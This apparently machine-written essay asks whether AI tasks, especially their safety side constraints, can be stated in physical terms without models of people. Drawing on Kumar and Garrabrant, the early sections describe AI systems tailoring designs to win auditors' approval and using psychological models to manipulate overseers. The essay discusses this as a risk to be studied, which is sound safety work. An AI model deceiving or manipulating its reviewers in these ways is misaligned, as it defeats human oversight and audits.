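# Stating targets and safety constraints in physical terms

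## Targets, constraints and AI systems without models of people

In AI safety, specification means stating what a system should do so precisely that a system following the statement literally also gives its users what they wanted. In most research on specification, the system learns from human ratings, choices or corrections, and in doing so forms some picture of what humans like and how they judge. A less common approach is to confine a powerful system to a technical domain such as chemistry or materials science, keep knowledge of people out of it as far as possible, and use it only for problems in that domain.

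An AI system without a model of people cannot follow an instruction to "make something useful", because usefulness depends on people. Its users have to state each task in physical terms such as masses, temperatures, forces and concentrations. This is easy for part of a task. A customer who wants a strong alloy can specify a stress in megapascals, and a testing machine can measure whether a sample withstands it. But the customer also expects that nobody will die making the alloy, usually without saying so, and that expectation is much harder to state in physical units.

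### The case against human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out the reasons for building AI systems without models of people. Ramana Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. They use "human model" to mean a representation inside an AI system of human preferences, judgement or behaviour. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to check whether they have got it, such as approval or how good a design looks to someone with limited time to study it. A system that learns from people learns the checking procedures, and the results of these can differ from what people want.

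Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about audits. Suppose that an advanced system designs a mass transit network for a new city. Before deciding whether to build it, the builders test the system on invented data for a fake city, then on stranger data, and each time it returns a sensible-looking design with supporting metrics and arguments. If the system models transport but not the people who review its designs, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design, because the system could not have tailored it to impress them. If the system also models its reviewers accurately, the design may look good partly because the system tailored it to win their approval. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this using mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The more information the system's outputs share with the auditors' judgement, the less independent the audit.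 They compare this to an exam, where marks are a poorer guide to how well a student knows the subject if the student prepared by working through past papers.

They admit that leaving out human models doesn't entirely solve this problem, but they expect the remaining pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that optimises against a human model as it works. Some pressure remains because, when auditors reject a design and the engineers debug the system and try again, the cycle favours whatever version gets past the auditors, flawed or not. Their expectation seems right, if only because engineers can repeat this cycle far fewer times.

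Kumar and Garrabrant's other large concern is bugs. The first advanced systems may contain ordinary programming mistakes, and they would rather such mistakes happened in a system with little information about people. A sign error in the objective of a puzzle-solver produces a system that works against solving puzzles, while the same error in a system with a detailed representation of human values produces one that works against those values. A system with an accurate psychological model is also close in design to one that manipulates its overseers, since the same model predicts which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will miss. And if a system acts to satisfy human values, an outsider can gain leverage over it by threatening those values. Two lesser worries are that a detailed simulation of a person might be capable of suffering, and that a system which predicts goal-directed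 people might develop goal-directed parts of its own. They think the extra risk of such parts is small.

People can make a system safer by overseeing its reasoning as well as its output, but a system that gets feedback on its reasoning will pick up information about the people who give it. Excluding all information about people would therefore rule out this kind of oversight. The field has not excluded such information. Kumar and Garrabrant, who did not present their arguments as decisive, judged an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Large language models since then have learned mostly from human text.

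Kumar and Garrabrant write that, without human models, it is unclear how to specify "desired (and only desired) behaviour" in complex domains. They list this under usefulness, and it is the difficulty that matters most for stating tasks. People have to turn useful tasks into "well-specified, human-independent tasks", either unaided or with help from systems that don't model people, and Kumar and Garrabrant have no method for doing this. Their own transit example is hard to specify this way, because a transit network exists to carry people and its specification can hardly leave them out. Theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing are easier to state, but it is unclear how anyone gets from the solution to a better future. They also warn that explicit specifications are fragile because people usually leave out things they care about.

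Much of the difficulty comes from the word "only" in the phrase. An instruction can name the desired thing, but to get only that, it must also exclude everything undesired.

### A process to design

Designing a chemical process is about as remote from human affairs as industrial work gets. An AI system might be asked to design one that makes a given compound from 100 kg of feed (raw material) a day at a yield of at least 90 per cent, without harming anyone, disrupting the town or producing unacceptable byproducts. Yield is the share of the theoretically possible output that the process delivers.

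The target, or required result, is the yield of at least 90 per cent. The three clauses after "without" are side constraints. The system must meet them however it reaches the target, and may not relax them to get closer to it. A side effect is any change the process causes on the way to the target that is not part of the target, such as a warmer river, a smell, or a queue of lorries at the school gate.

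*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) divides a task in the same way. In its example, the positive goal is to keep a house clean, and the constraints are that the system must not harm visitors or damage their property. The paper also gives a practical reason for the division. Goals differ between systems, but many systems can share the same safety constraints, so regulators can write these once as a common standard and engineers can test them more thoroughly than they could test a new set for every product. Such a standard would presumably cover the chemistry system too, and regulators would have written it with people in mind.

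The term "side constraint" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in chapter 3 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for limits on what anyone may do to an individual. Nozick treated the right not to be killed as a limit of this kind, rather than as a goal of minimising killings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates his view with a case in which A can stop W from killing X, Y and Z only by killing B. Someone whose goal was to minimise killings would kill B, since one person would die instead of three. On Nozick's view, A must not kill B, because the constraint applies to A's own actions and not to the total number of killings.

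In the chemical plant, the constraint against harm therefore applies only to the effects of the process. The system has no mandate to reduce accidents elsewhere in the town, and it may not justify injuring an operator on the grounds that the compound will cure three patients. This constraint is narrower than "minimise harm" and easier for a system with little knowledge of people to follow.

### Constraint or penalty

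Engineers often deal with an unwanted effect by subtracting a penalty for it from the score. Suppose that the system earns one point for each per cent of yield, above 90 as well as below, and loses 5 points for each person whom the process injures in a year:

- Process A: yield 91 per cent, no injuries, score 91.
- Process B: yield 97 per cent, one injury, score 97 − 5 = 92.

With the penalty, the system picks B. A hard constraint removes B before the system compares yields, so the system would pick A even if B's yield were 99.

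A larger penalty reduces the risk of injury that the system will accept for a higher yield, but the system will still accept some. With a penalty of 100 points per injury, B scores −3, and no process that is certain to injure someone can beat a harmless one, because no yield exceeds 100 per cent. But injuries are mostly risks rather than certainties. If B has a one-in-fifty chance of causing a single injury, the expected penalty is 2 points and B leads again, 95 to 91.

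Hard constraints also have to allow for some risk. Every chemical plant has some chance of hurting someone, so a constraint that demanded no chance at all would forbid every process. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) allows constraints to be probabilities with a threshold, as long as the system filters its options through them before ranking those that remain. If no option passes, the paper suggests, the system may have to ask for clarification, refuse, or refer the matter to someone else. If every process that reaches 90 per cent puts someone at a risk above the threshold, the system should report that no acceptable process exists.

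Philosophers disagree about how absolute a constraint should be. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues for absolute constraints on safety grounds. People may not know what goals an advanced system has, and if those goals turn out to be bad, the system will do less damage if it refuses certain means whatever its goals are. The paper draws on the kind of ethics in which no number of cured headaches could justify a killing. Nozick left open, in a footnote, whether avoiding "catastrophic moral horror" might justify breaking a constraint. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, objects that Nozick's chapter slides from "to some extent" to "entirely", and large enough stakes could override a constraint that holds only to some extent. This dispute matters little for the chemical plant, because the constraint there has to hold against a gain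 of a few points of yield, which neither side thinks is worth a life.

### Neutral and human-relative terms

A term is neutral if someone who knows physics and chemistry, but nothing about human bodies, minds or institutions, could determine whether it applies. A term is human-relative if whether it applies depends on facts about humans.

"Yield" seems at first to pass the test, because the chemist can measure it by weighing and analysis once told which compound to look for. "Toxic" fails because the chemist could work out how a molecule reacts with any substance they were given, but wouldn't know which substances a human liver contains. "Disruptive" and "unacceptable" depend on facts about minds and institutions as well, such as when the town sleeps or what its regulators permit.

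The test concerns how a term is applied, not why someone chose it. Somebody presumably chose 90 per cent after looking at prices, but the chemist can check the figure without knowing anything about money. A task stated in neutral terms may therefore still contain information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even seemingly independent tasks reveal a little about the human motives behind them, and a capable enough system might infer something about its makers from a request for a painkiller.

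People fill in much of a constraint's content from intuition and barely notice doing so, but a system without models of people has no such intuitions. Nozick, for example, never listed everything that his constraints forbid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he was content to let readers supply the content from their intuitions, which would rule out killing, assaulting, maiming and enslaving.

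### The argument

The case against stating a whole task in physical terms runs as follows:

1. People can often state the target of a technical task in neutral terms.
2. The terms in its side constraints, such as "harm", "disruption" and "unacceptable", are human-relative.
3. Side constraints range over all the side effects of the task, so no finite list of neutral conditions can replace them.

Therefore the side constraints bring human categories back into a task whose target had left them out.

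Premise 1 mainly explains why the problem is easy to miss. Anyone who looks only at the yield will think the whole task is technical.

Premise 2 would prove little by itself, because many words defined relative to humans can be replaced with neutral ones. A drinking-water standard turns "safe to drink" into a table of concentrations, which the chemist who has never heard of humans could apply. If someone could write such a table for "without harming anyone", the system could follow it without information about its purpose. Premise 3 is the claim that nobody could finish that table, because a process may cause harm in a way that nobody thought to list.

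Kumar and Garrabrant would like researchers to develop "human-independent methods to measure negative side effects". If the argument is sound, a method that used no information about people might measure side effects, but it could not identify which of them were bad.

The conclusion leaves open whether engineers or the system must translate human categories into physical terms. If engineers can do all of it beforehand, the system doesn't need a model of people, and the benefits relating to audits and bugs remain. If the system has to do some of it while designing the process, it needs such a model, and those benefits shrink or disappear.

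The main reply to the argument is that engineers need not translate "harm" if they can replace the constraint with physical bounds, which are limits on measurable quantities such as a mass flow, a temperature, a force or a region of space. The bounds must be tight enough to rule out every harmful process.

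## How far yield, strength and binding affinity are neutral

The first premise is that people can often state the target of a technical task in neutral terms. The standard examples are the yield of a reaction, the strength of a material and the binding affinity of a drug (how tightly it binds to the protein it acts on). Each has a formula, and a laboratory can measure every quantity in it.

Human purposes can still enter a target through the meaning of the term, the number attached to it, or the reason for setting it. Only a purpose in the meaning makes the term human-relative. Suppose a manufacturer orders oven-door glass that stays rigid up to 700 °C. The order exists because people bake, and the number comes from how hot kitchen ovens get, plus a margin. But the meaning of "rigid" is neutral, because a furnace test settles whether the glass sags. If the number is badly chosen, glass that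 meets the target will still disappoint the buyer.

### Yield

The formula for yield is:

yield = amount of product obtained ÷ maximum amount theoretically obtainable × 100 per cent

Chemists make aspirin by reacting salicylic acid with acetic anhydride. Each molecule of salicylic acid can become one molecule of aspirin, and the aspirin molecule is heavier (a molecular mass of 180.16 against 138.12). So 100 kg of salicylic acid could give at most 100 × 180.16 ÷ 138.12 = 130.4 kg of aspirin. A plant that gets 117.4 kg has a yield of 90 per cent.

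Chemicool's glossary entry *theoretical yield* defines the maximum for "a specified product", so someone has to choose the product. The reaction that makes aspirin also produces acetic acid, up to 43.5 kg from the same 100 kg of feed. A company that sold acetic acid could run the same vessel and treat the aspirin as waste. The chemistry doesn't determine which compound is the product, but a structural formula is enough to state the choice. "Yield" is therefore incomplete until the product is named, as in "yield of aspirin", which is neutral.

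The chemist also needs to know which definition of yield the customer is using. The IUPAC Gold Book's *yield* entry, which comes from a glossary of biotechnology terms, relates the product formed to the raw material consumed, for instance in kilograms of each. A yield of 0.9 would then mean 90 kg of aspirin from 100 kg of salicylic acid, which is only 69 per cent of the theoretical maximum. One more line in the specification removes the ambiguity, and the only knowledge of people needed to write it is what this customer meant.

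### Tensile strength

A testing machine measures tensile strength by pulling a sample until it breaks. The international standard for this test, ISO's *Metallic materials* (2019), defines stress as the force divided by the sample's original cross-sectional area, and tensile strength as the stress at the maximum force:

tensile strength = maximum force ÷ original cross-sectional area

A round bar 10 mm across has a cross-section of 78.5 mm². If the force peaks at 39,300 newtons, the tensile strength is 39,300 ÷ 78.5, or about 500 newtons per square millimetre, which is 500 megapascals (MPa).

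The word "original" matters because metal gets thinner as it stretches. If the bar has shrunk to 65 mm² when the force peaks, the metal is then carrying about 605 MPa, but its strength under the standard is still 500 MPa. The result can also depend on how fast the sample is stretched. The American equivalent, ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Tension Testing of Metallic Materials* (2003), by default allows a rate of 5 to 50 per cent of the sample's length per minute, and warns that differences within this range can significantly affect the result for many materials. A customer who asks for 500 MPa therefore has to specify the test and its speed.

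The test procedures themselves depend partly on human purposes. ASTM lets the limits on testing speed depend partly on what the results are for. It also specifies tests at room temperature, a range based on the conditions people like indoors. But the laboratory receives the speed limits as rates, and ASTM defines room temperature as 50 to 100 °F (10 to 38 °C), so the chemist can apply both without knowing about those uses or preferences.

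The intended load is harder to specify. Suppose the alloy is for the cables of a footbridge. An engineer has to estimate how tightly people will pack onto the bridge to watch fireworks, and set the required strength accordingly. The engineer also has to decide whether tensile strength is the right property, since a cable that holds a steady pull may still crack after years of swaying. ASTM cautions that samples cut from a part may not fully represent the strength of the finished product or its behaviour in service. An alloy can pass a 500 MPa strength test and the bridge can still fail. "Strong enough for the bridge" is human-relative, because turning it into "500 MPa" requires knowing how people will use the bridge.

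### Binding affinity

A drug molecule, or ligand, attaches to its protein and comes off again over and over. When the two processes balance, the concentrations of free protein [P], free ligand [L] and joined pairs [PL] give the dissociation constant:

K<sub>D</sub> = [P][L] ÷ [PL]

K<sub>D</sub> is the concentration of free ligand at which half of the protein has a ligand attached, so a lower value means tighter binding. With a K<sub>D</sub> of 1 nanomolar (a billionth of a mole per litre), 9 nanomolar of free ligand occupies 90 per cent of the protein.

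Chemists often convert K<sub>D</sub> into an energy, the standard free energy of binding:

ΔG° = RT ln(K<sub>D</sub> ÷ C°)

R is the gas constant, T is the temperature in kelvin, and C° is a reference concentration, by convention 1 mole per litre. At 298 K (25 °C), RT is 0.592 kcal/mol. If K<sub>D</sub> is 1 nanomolar, K<sub>D</sub>/C° is 10⁻⁹ and its natural logarithm is −20.7, so ΔG° is about −12.3 kcal/mol.

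The reference concentration, C°, is arbitrary, as Kenny (2019) stresses in *The nature of ligand efficiency*. Each tenfold increase in C° lowers ΔG° by 1.36 kcal/mol at 298 K, so chemists who used 1 millimole per litre as their reference would report −8.2 kcal/mol for the same molecule and protein. Being arbitrary does not make the convention human-relative, and a customer can avoid the issue by giving K<sub>D</sub> directly. The protein usually comes from a human body, but the customer can identify it by its amino acid sequence without mentioning that.

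Published values of K<sub>D</sub> are less reliable than the formula. K<sub>D</sub> is defined only at equilibrium, so experimenters have to show that waiting longer would not change the result. *How to measure and evaluate binding affinities* surveyed 100 studies of proteins that bind RNA. Of the 76 that did not rely solely on techniques that record binding over time, it found only 6 that had varied the waiting time. Some of the reported figures may well be wrong, but a chemist could find and correct the errors without knowing anything about people.

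The number in the binding affinity target comes from medicine. According to *The role of NMR in leveraging dynamics and entropy in drug design*, potential drugs with optimised structures typically bind at 10 nanomolar or less, while the first candidates from a screen usually bind at least a hundred times more weakly. People want tight binding only as a proxy for patients getting better.

Merck's drug verubecestat shows that a drug can have its intended chemical effect without helping patients. It blocks BACE1, an enzyme that helps produce amyloid-β, a protein fragment that forms clumps in Alzheimer's disease. Merck's chemists had modified an earlier compound partly to improve its binding affinity, according to *Novel Anti-Alzheimer's Therapeutic Molecules Targeting Amyloid Precursor Protein Processing*. *New treatments in Alzheimer's disease* summarises a trial in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's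 that gave 653 patients 12 mg a day, 652 patients 40 mg and 653 a placebo. Amyloid-β in patients' spinal fluid fell significantly, so the drug was having its intended chemical effect. But scores for cognition and daily functioning were no better than on placebo, and the trial ended five months early for futility. The treated groups also had more adverse events, including falls and suicidal ideation. In a second trial, in patients at an earlier stage, cognition and daily function were worse on the drug than on placebo, according to *The neuroprotective effects of targeting key factors of neuronal cell death*.

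BACE1 acts on many substances besides the amyloid precursor, which was a reason for caution about blocking it, and *Further analyses of the safety of verubecestat* notes that animal studies had suggested that doing so might impair cognition. A target of "K<sub>D</sub> of at most 10 nanomolar for BACE1" is neutral, but a drug could meet it and still leave patients worse off. This doesn't contradict the premise, which is about how people can state a target, not whether they have chosen the right one. But someone who understands patients has to choose the protein.

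Kenny makes a similar division within drug design. Chemists can clearly define strong binding to the intended protein and weak binding to proteins the drug should not affect. Controllability of exposure, where exposure means how much of the drug reaches the right place in the body and for how long, is much harder to define. Chemists generally cannot even measure a drug's free concentration inside a living patient's cells.

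### Comfortable, tasty and legible

Other targets are defined in terms of people. A typeface is legible if people can read it, which depends on their eyesight, the reading distance and the alphabet they learnt. A printer could measure the height of the letters and their contrast with the paper, but a page of large black squiggles would score well on both, and nobody could read it.

A comfortable room is a little easier to specify, since a temperature range covers part of what people mean, but 20 °C suits someone in a jumper and is chilly for someone getting out of the bath. "Tasty" is harder to specify. A recipe can fix the salt and sugar to the gram, but the only way to find out whether the sauce is tasty is to have people taste it, and they will disagree. In a task like this, a constraint such as a limit on salt may be easier to state than the target.

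The premise therefore holds often, but not always. Neutral targets are probably most common where companies buy and sell to a specification, because buyers and sellers have opposed interests and need a figure that neither can dispute. ASTM considers its tension tests satisfactory for accepting commercial shipments, and says that the trade has used them extensively for this. For goals that aren't traded this way, such as a pleasant park or a good school, there may be no such figure to give the system.

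### A design system that takes numbers

Materials science already has AI systems that take their targets as numbers. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) presents MatterGen, a Microsoft diffusion model that generates crystal structures. The researchers trained it on 607,683 stable structures by scrambling them step by step and teaching a neural network to undo the scrambling. To design a material, MatterGen starts from a random arrangement of atoms and gradually refines the elements, their positions and the shape of the repeating cell. The researchers then trained versions of it on materials labelled with a particular property, so that a user can request a value for that property. They call these requests "property constraints", but a value the design is supposed to reach is a target, not a side constraint.

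One request was for a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 400 gigapascals, which only two materials in the labelled data exceeded. Limited to 180 calculations of this property, MatterGen found 106 new, stable structures above that value. Screening existing candidates under the same limit found 40.

The researchers also tried to make four of the generated materials and succeeded with one, a tantalum chromium oxide designed for 200 GPa. Simulation predicted 222 GPa. Four measurements on the sample gave an average of 158 GPa and a maximum of 169. Zeni and colleagues describe the result as within 20 per cent of the target. That is true of the maximum, which they prefer because the powder sample was probably not fully compact, but the average falls 21 per cent short. Because the target was a number, readers can judge the miss for themselves without asking whether anyone likes the material.

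A request can leave out its human reason altogether. In *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026), researchers asked MatterGen for structures containing only hafnium, zirconium and oxygen, with an energy about 0.1 electronvolts per atom above that of the most stable alternatives. They chose 0.1 because the electrically useful form of such oxides typically lies about 0.05 above the most stable form, and they wanted room for error. The number therefore comes mostly from physics, and MatterGen receives no information about the semiconductor devices that motivated the request.

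MatterGen's target for magnets was partly economic. Many strong permanent magnets contain rare earth elements, whose supply is at risk. Zeni and colleagues therefore asked for a magnetic density of 0.2 per cubic ångström, a measure of magnetisation per unit of volume, and a score of 1,250 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). Economists use this index to measure how far a few suppliers dominate a market. A chemical element's score is the sum of countries' squared percentage shares of its world production or reserves. If three countries produce 50, 30 and 20 per cent of an element, it scores 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. An element that ten countries produce in equal amounts scores 1,000. A material's score is the average over its elements, weighted by mass, so a material made of half of each by mass would score 2,400.

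Scores below 1,500 count as low supply risk. *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that this threshold comes from US competition authorities, which used it to classify markets.

When both values were requested, the new stable structures clustered closely around them, although the training data had very few examples there. Cobalt and gadolinium, which are common in magnets with supply problems, almost disappeared from the designs. In its developers' tests, a later model, *Materium* (2025), responded clearly to requests for magnetic density, but the HHI scores of its designs correlated only weakly with those requested.

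It is less certain that the proposed materials would work as magnets, because their magnetic densities were calculated on the assumption that the atoms' magnetic moments all point the same way. In some of the proposed iron and manganese oxides the moments cancel out, so these materials would make poor magnets even though their calculated densities meet the target. Zeni and colleagues acknowledge that a practical magnet also needs a suitable magnetic order, a high enough working temperature and resistance to demagnetisation.

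"Low supply-chain risk" is a human-relative term, even when expressed as a number. The score depends on national borders and on what each country mines, which no study of the atoms could reveal. MatterGen doesn't need this information because, as with the drinking-water standard, people had already put their knowledge into a table, which gives each element a score based on trade and geological statistics. But if a large new mine opens, an element's score can change while its chemistry stays the same, so someone who follows mining has to keep the table up to date.

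Before choosing materials to make in the laboratory, the researchers similarly barred MatterGen from using 27 elements, including beryllium and thallium, because they were toxic, expensive, scarce or hard to handle. MatterGen needed only the list, which the researchers drew up using what they knew about toxicity and prices.

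## Why harm, disruption and unacceptable byproducts are human-relative

The argument's second premise is that the terms in side constraints, such as "harm", "disruption" and "unacceptable", are human-relative. But they depend on different facts about people, and some are much closer to chemical descriptions than others.

### Harm as a comparison

The most widely held definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. In the wording that Carlson (2018) gives as standard, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it. Suppose a valve leaks solvent vapour and an operator spends a week in hospital. Without the leak she would have spent the week at home, which is better, so the leak harmed her.

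The philosopher Ben Bradley raised two kinds of case that the counterfactual comparative account of harm seems to get wrong. In one, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, when Batman merely failed to benefit him. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* counts such cases among the most serious challenges to the account.

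In the other case, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Philosophers call this pre-emption. The same puzzle could arise at a chemical plant if a gas leak killed an operator moments before a boiler explosion that would have killed them anyway.

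Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, notes that the pre-emption problem has led some philosophers to suggest giving up the notion of harm altogether. One of them, Bradley, calls harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" (quoted in Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022, *A Causal Analysis of Harm*).

Others have tried to repair the account. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, gives priority to the alternatives that bear on the question a situation raises. That seems a sensible way to handle such cases, but physics does not determine which alternatives bear on the question. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, traces both of Bradley's problems to people's unstated views about well-being, which shape their judgements of harm but do not belong in the account.

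Some definitions of harm don't use the comparison. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) summarises Elizabeth Harman's definition, under which an act harms someone if it causes pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. These are mostly bodily conditions. But Richens and colleagues point out that a thief who steals half of a lottery jackpot arguably harms the winner, who is still rich and in perfect health. Rabenberg's *Harm* reports that Seana Shiffrin defines a harm as a condition that conflicts seriously enough with a person's will, so applying her definition requires knowing what the person wants.

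### What the formal definitions leave open

Automated systems have no informal sense of harm to fall back on, so Beckers and colleagues wrote a formal definition. It starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. They add a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person, and a default utility d, a level with which to compare the actual outcome. An action x with outcome o harms the person if both of these conditions hold:

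- **H1:** u(o) < d.
- **H2:** For some alternative action x′ and outcome o′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

H2 deals with pre-emption through its definition of "caused", which allows some facts to stay fixed while others change. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If that fact stays fixed and the heart attack is removed, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. H1 deals with the golf clubs, because if the default is Robin's life without new clubs, he has not fallen below it.

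Another of their examples shows how much depends on the default. A customer considers leaving a waiter a tip of 20 per cent, then leaves nothing. Let the waiter's utility be the tip as a fraction of the bill, so that u(o) = 0 and u(o′) = 0.2. H2 holds, because the customer's decision caused the waiter to get nothing rather than 20 per cent. Whether H1 holds depends on the country:

- In the United States, where waiters expect tips, d = 0.2. Since 0 is less than 0.2, H1 holds and the customer harmed the waiter.
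- In a European country where nobody expects a tip, d = 0. Since 0 is not less than 0, H1 fails and the customer did no harm.

*Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three researchers, measures the size of a harm by taking the lower of the default and the alternative's utility, then subtracting the utility of what happened. That gives a harm of 0.2 in the United States and 0 in Europe. The same money stays in the same pocket in both countries, and weighing the objects on the table would not show which default applies.

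Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing a default. They expect reasonable people to disagree, for instance about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain has harmed the patient. They regard this as a merit of the definition, because it shows that the disagreement is about which default to choose.

People can also disagree about which alternatives to include. In another example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its design allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. It steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. The manufacturer recognises two options, steering into the fence or doing nothing. On that model the car harmed Bob, but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob adds a third option, alerting him, and is sure that he would have swerved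 round the obstacle. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. The definition makes clear that they disagree about the available options, but it does not settle who is right.

Richens and colleagues use a default action in place of a default utility. For an action with outcome y, they calculate

harm = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here y\* runs over the outcomes the default action might have produced, P(y\*) is the probability of each given what actually happened, and U is the person's utility function. For simplicity, the formula assumes that utility depends only on the outcome. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses count.

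They apply this to a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the others, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Either way, 80 per cent survive. Survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment. Treatment 1 then has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who dies would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20 per cent it kills would have recovered untreated. This fits doctors' preference for treatment 1.

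Suppose nobody treats the patient. For a bystander with no duty of care, the default is no treatment, so the expected harm is 0. For a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1, the default is treatment 1, which would have raised the chance of survival from 50 to 80 per cent, so the expected harm is 0.3. The disease takes the same course in both cases. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to the practitioner.

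Even a utility function and a default action may not be enough to determine whether an action is harmful. Richens and colleagues describe a case in which Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two, and another in which Alice shoots Bob dead before Eve can torture him to death. The causal models are identical once the variables are relabelled, yet intuitively Alice harms Bob only in the first case. Richens and colleagues get both verdicts by leaving out the effect on Eve's behaviour in the theft and including it in the shooting. Somebody has to make that choice, because it can't be derived from the causal model.

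The two groups disagree about which kind of default is better. Beckers and colleagues object that if a doctor gives the usual treatment and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, comparing the outcome with that of the usual treatment shows no harm. Richens and colleagues would compare it with no treatment instead. They object that if Alice steals from Bob and Eve reimburses him in full, Bob is no worse off than his obvious default, so comparing his outcome with a default utility doesn't count the theft as harm. Both objections seem fair, but neither shows how to derive a default from physics.

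Measuring harm against a default can also produce a circular ranking when there are several options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an example with three tuberculosis treatments, compared in pairs. B is less harmful than A, and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A, so a doctor could not identify a least harmful treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which avoids the circularity but still requires a utility function.

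Later formal work also leaves people to choose which outcomes matter. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm as a lower outcome than a comparison action would have given, on a measure that the user supplies. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), the utility might track sensitive environmental variables. A programmer could set the utility to the temperature of a river, and a chemist could then do the calculation without knowing anything about people. But the result would measure harm only if whoever chose the river's temperature knew why it mattered.

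### Byproducts and waste

Whether the acetic acid from an aspirin plant is a byproduct depends on which compound the company wants. Once someone has named the product, a chemist can list everything else the plant produces. But the list doesn't show which items are unwelcome, and the law on waste suggests that their chemical composition often doesn't show this either.

The European Union's *Directive on Waste and Repealing Certain Directives* (2008) defines waste as anything that its holder discards, intends to discard or has to discard. EFRAG's *Waste*, an entry in a 2026 glossary for company reporting, repeats the definition. The directive treats a byproduct as something better than waste. A substance that the process was not primarily meant to make qualifies as a byproduct if it meets four conditions:

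- Its further use is certain.
- It needs no further processing beyond normal industrial practice.
- It is an integral part of the production process.
- Its use is lawful, and will do no overall harm to health or the environment.

Suppose a paint maker has a contract to buy all the acetic acid. If the paint maker goes bankrupt, further use is no longer certain, and the acid in the tank may become waste even though its chemical composition hasn't changed. Waste can also stop being waste after recycling or other recovery, but one of the European Union's conditions is that there is a market or demand for it.

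According to the European Commission's *Guidance on the interpretation of key provisions of Directive 2008/98/EC on waste*, the EU's Court of Justice looks at what a company does to infer whether it "intends to discard" something. If a quarry keeps leftover stone for an indefinite time in case somebody wants it, the stone is waste. An inspector still has to distinguish stone kept for a customer from stone kept because nobody wants it, and the two look the same from a distance. The guidance adds that no single factor is conclusive, and that something can be waste even if it has commercial value.

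Some of the rules do use physical thresholds. Oil that contains more than 50 parts per million of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial compounds, is waste because the law requires its holder to discard it. A chemist could apply that rule, like the drinking-water table, without knowing anything about people. But being on the EU's general list of wastes does not make a substance waste in all circumstances.

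Whether blast furnace slag counts as waste can depend on whether anyone has a use for it, which cannot be determined by examining the slag alone. Steelmakers produce it in huge quantities, and builders use it in cement and roads. England and Wales reclassified it as non-waste, and MHW Magazine's *Blast furnace slag Re-Classified* predicted that this would give the construction industry easier access to more than 3 million tonnes a year. ThyssenKrupp had been selling its slag for decades when a German environment ministry examined the material and agreed that it should not count as waste, according to AIST's *Environment Ministry and ThyssenKrupp to Recognize Slags as High Value Products*.

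### Disruption

Disrupting something means interrupting an activity that people rely on. Ten lorries passing a school at half past eight in the morning hold up several hundred children. The same lorries, with the same mass, speed and exhaust, wouldn't disrupt the school at three in the morning, because no lessons are scheduled then.

A plant can cause disruption without emitting anything. If a factory has sounded a whistle at noon for sixty years and the whole town eats lunch by it, a new process with no whistle will be quieter but will make people late.

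Disruption depends on what people are counting on, which can differ from what usually happens. Suppose engineers recorded traffic, noise and power use for a year and treated any large departure as a disruption. The chemist could apply this definition, but it would flag harmless changes and miss real disruptions. Traffic falls sharply on a public holiday and nobody complains. A smell that drives the guests indoors disrupts a Saturday wedding, even though last year's records contain no trace of the plans for it. If the water main bursts every week, bursts are statistically normal, but the neighbours still can't wash. Similarly, the waiter's missing tip is a loss only where people expect tips.

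### Unacceptable

Engineers' definition of "acceptable" refers directly to society. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, known as Guide 51, defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". It treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms and defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The 1999 edition's wording, which Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013) reproduces, is almost the same. A 2026 IEC guide on machines that work alongside people still supplements Guide 51.

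The ISO/IEC guide defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For a process that might release chlorine, a chemist could help estimate the probability of a release, but estimating how badly it would injure people takes a physiologist. Neither can say whether the risk is tolerable. The guide says this can depend on factors including society's values, what is achievable, suitability for purpose and cost-effectiveness. It also calls for reviews of the tolerable level, in particular when better technology makes a lower risk affordable, so a plant could become unacceptable even if nothing about the plant has changed.

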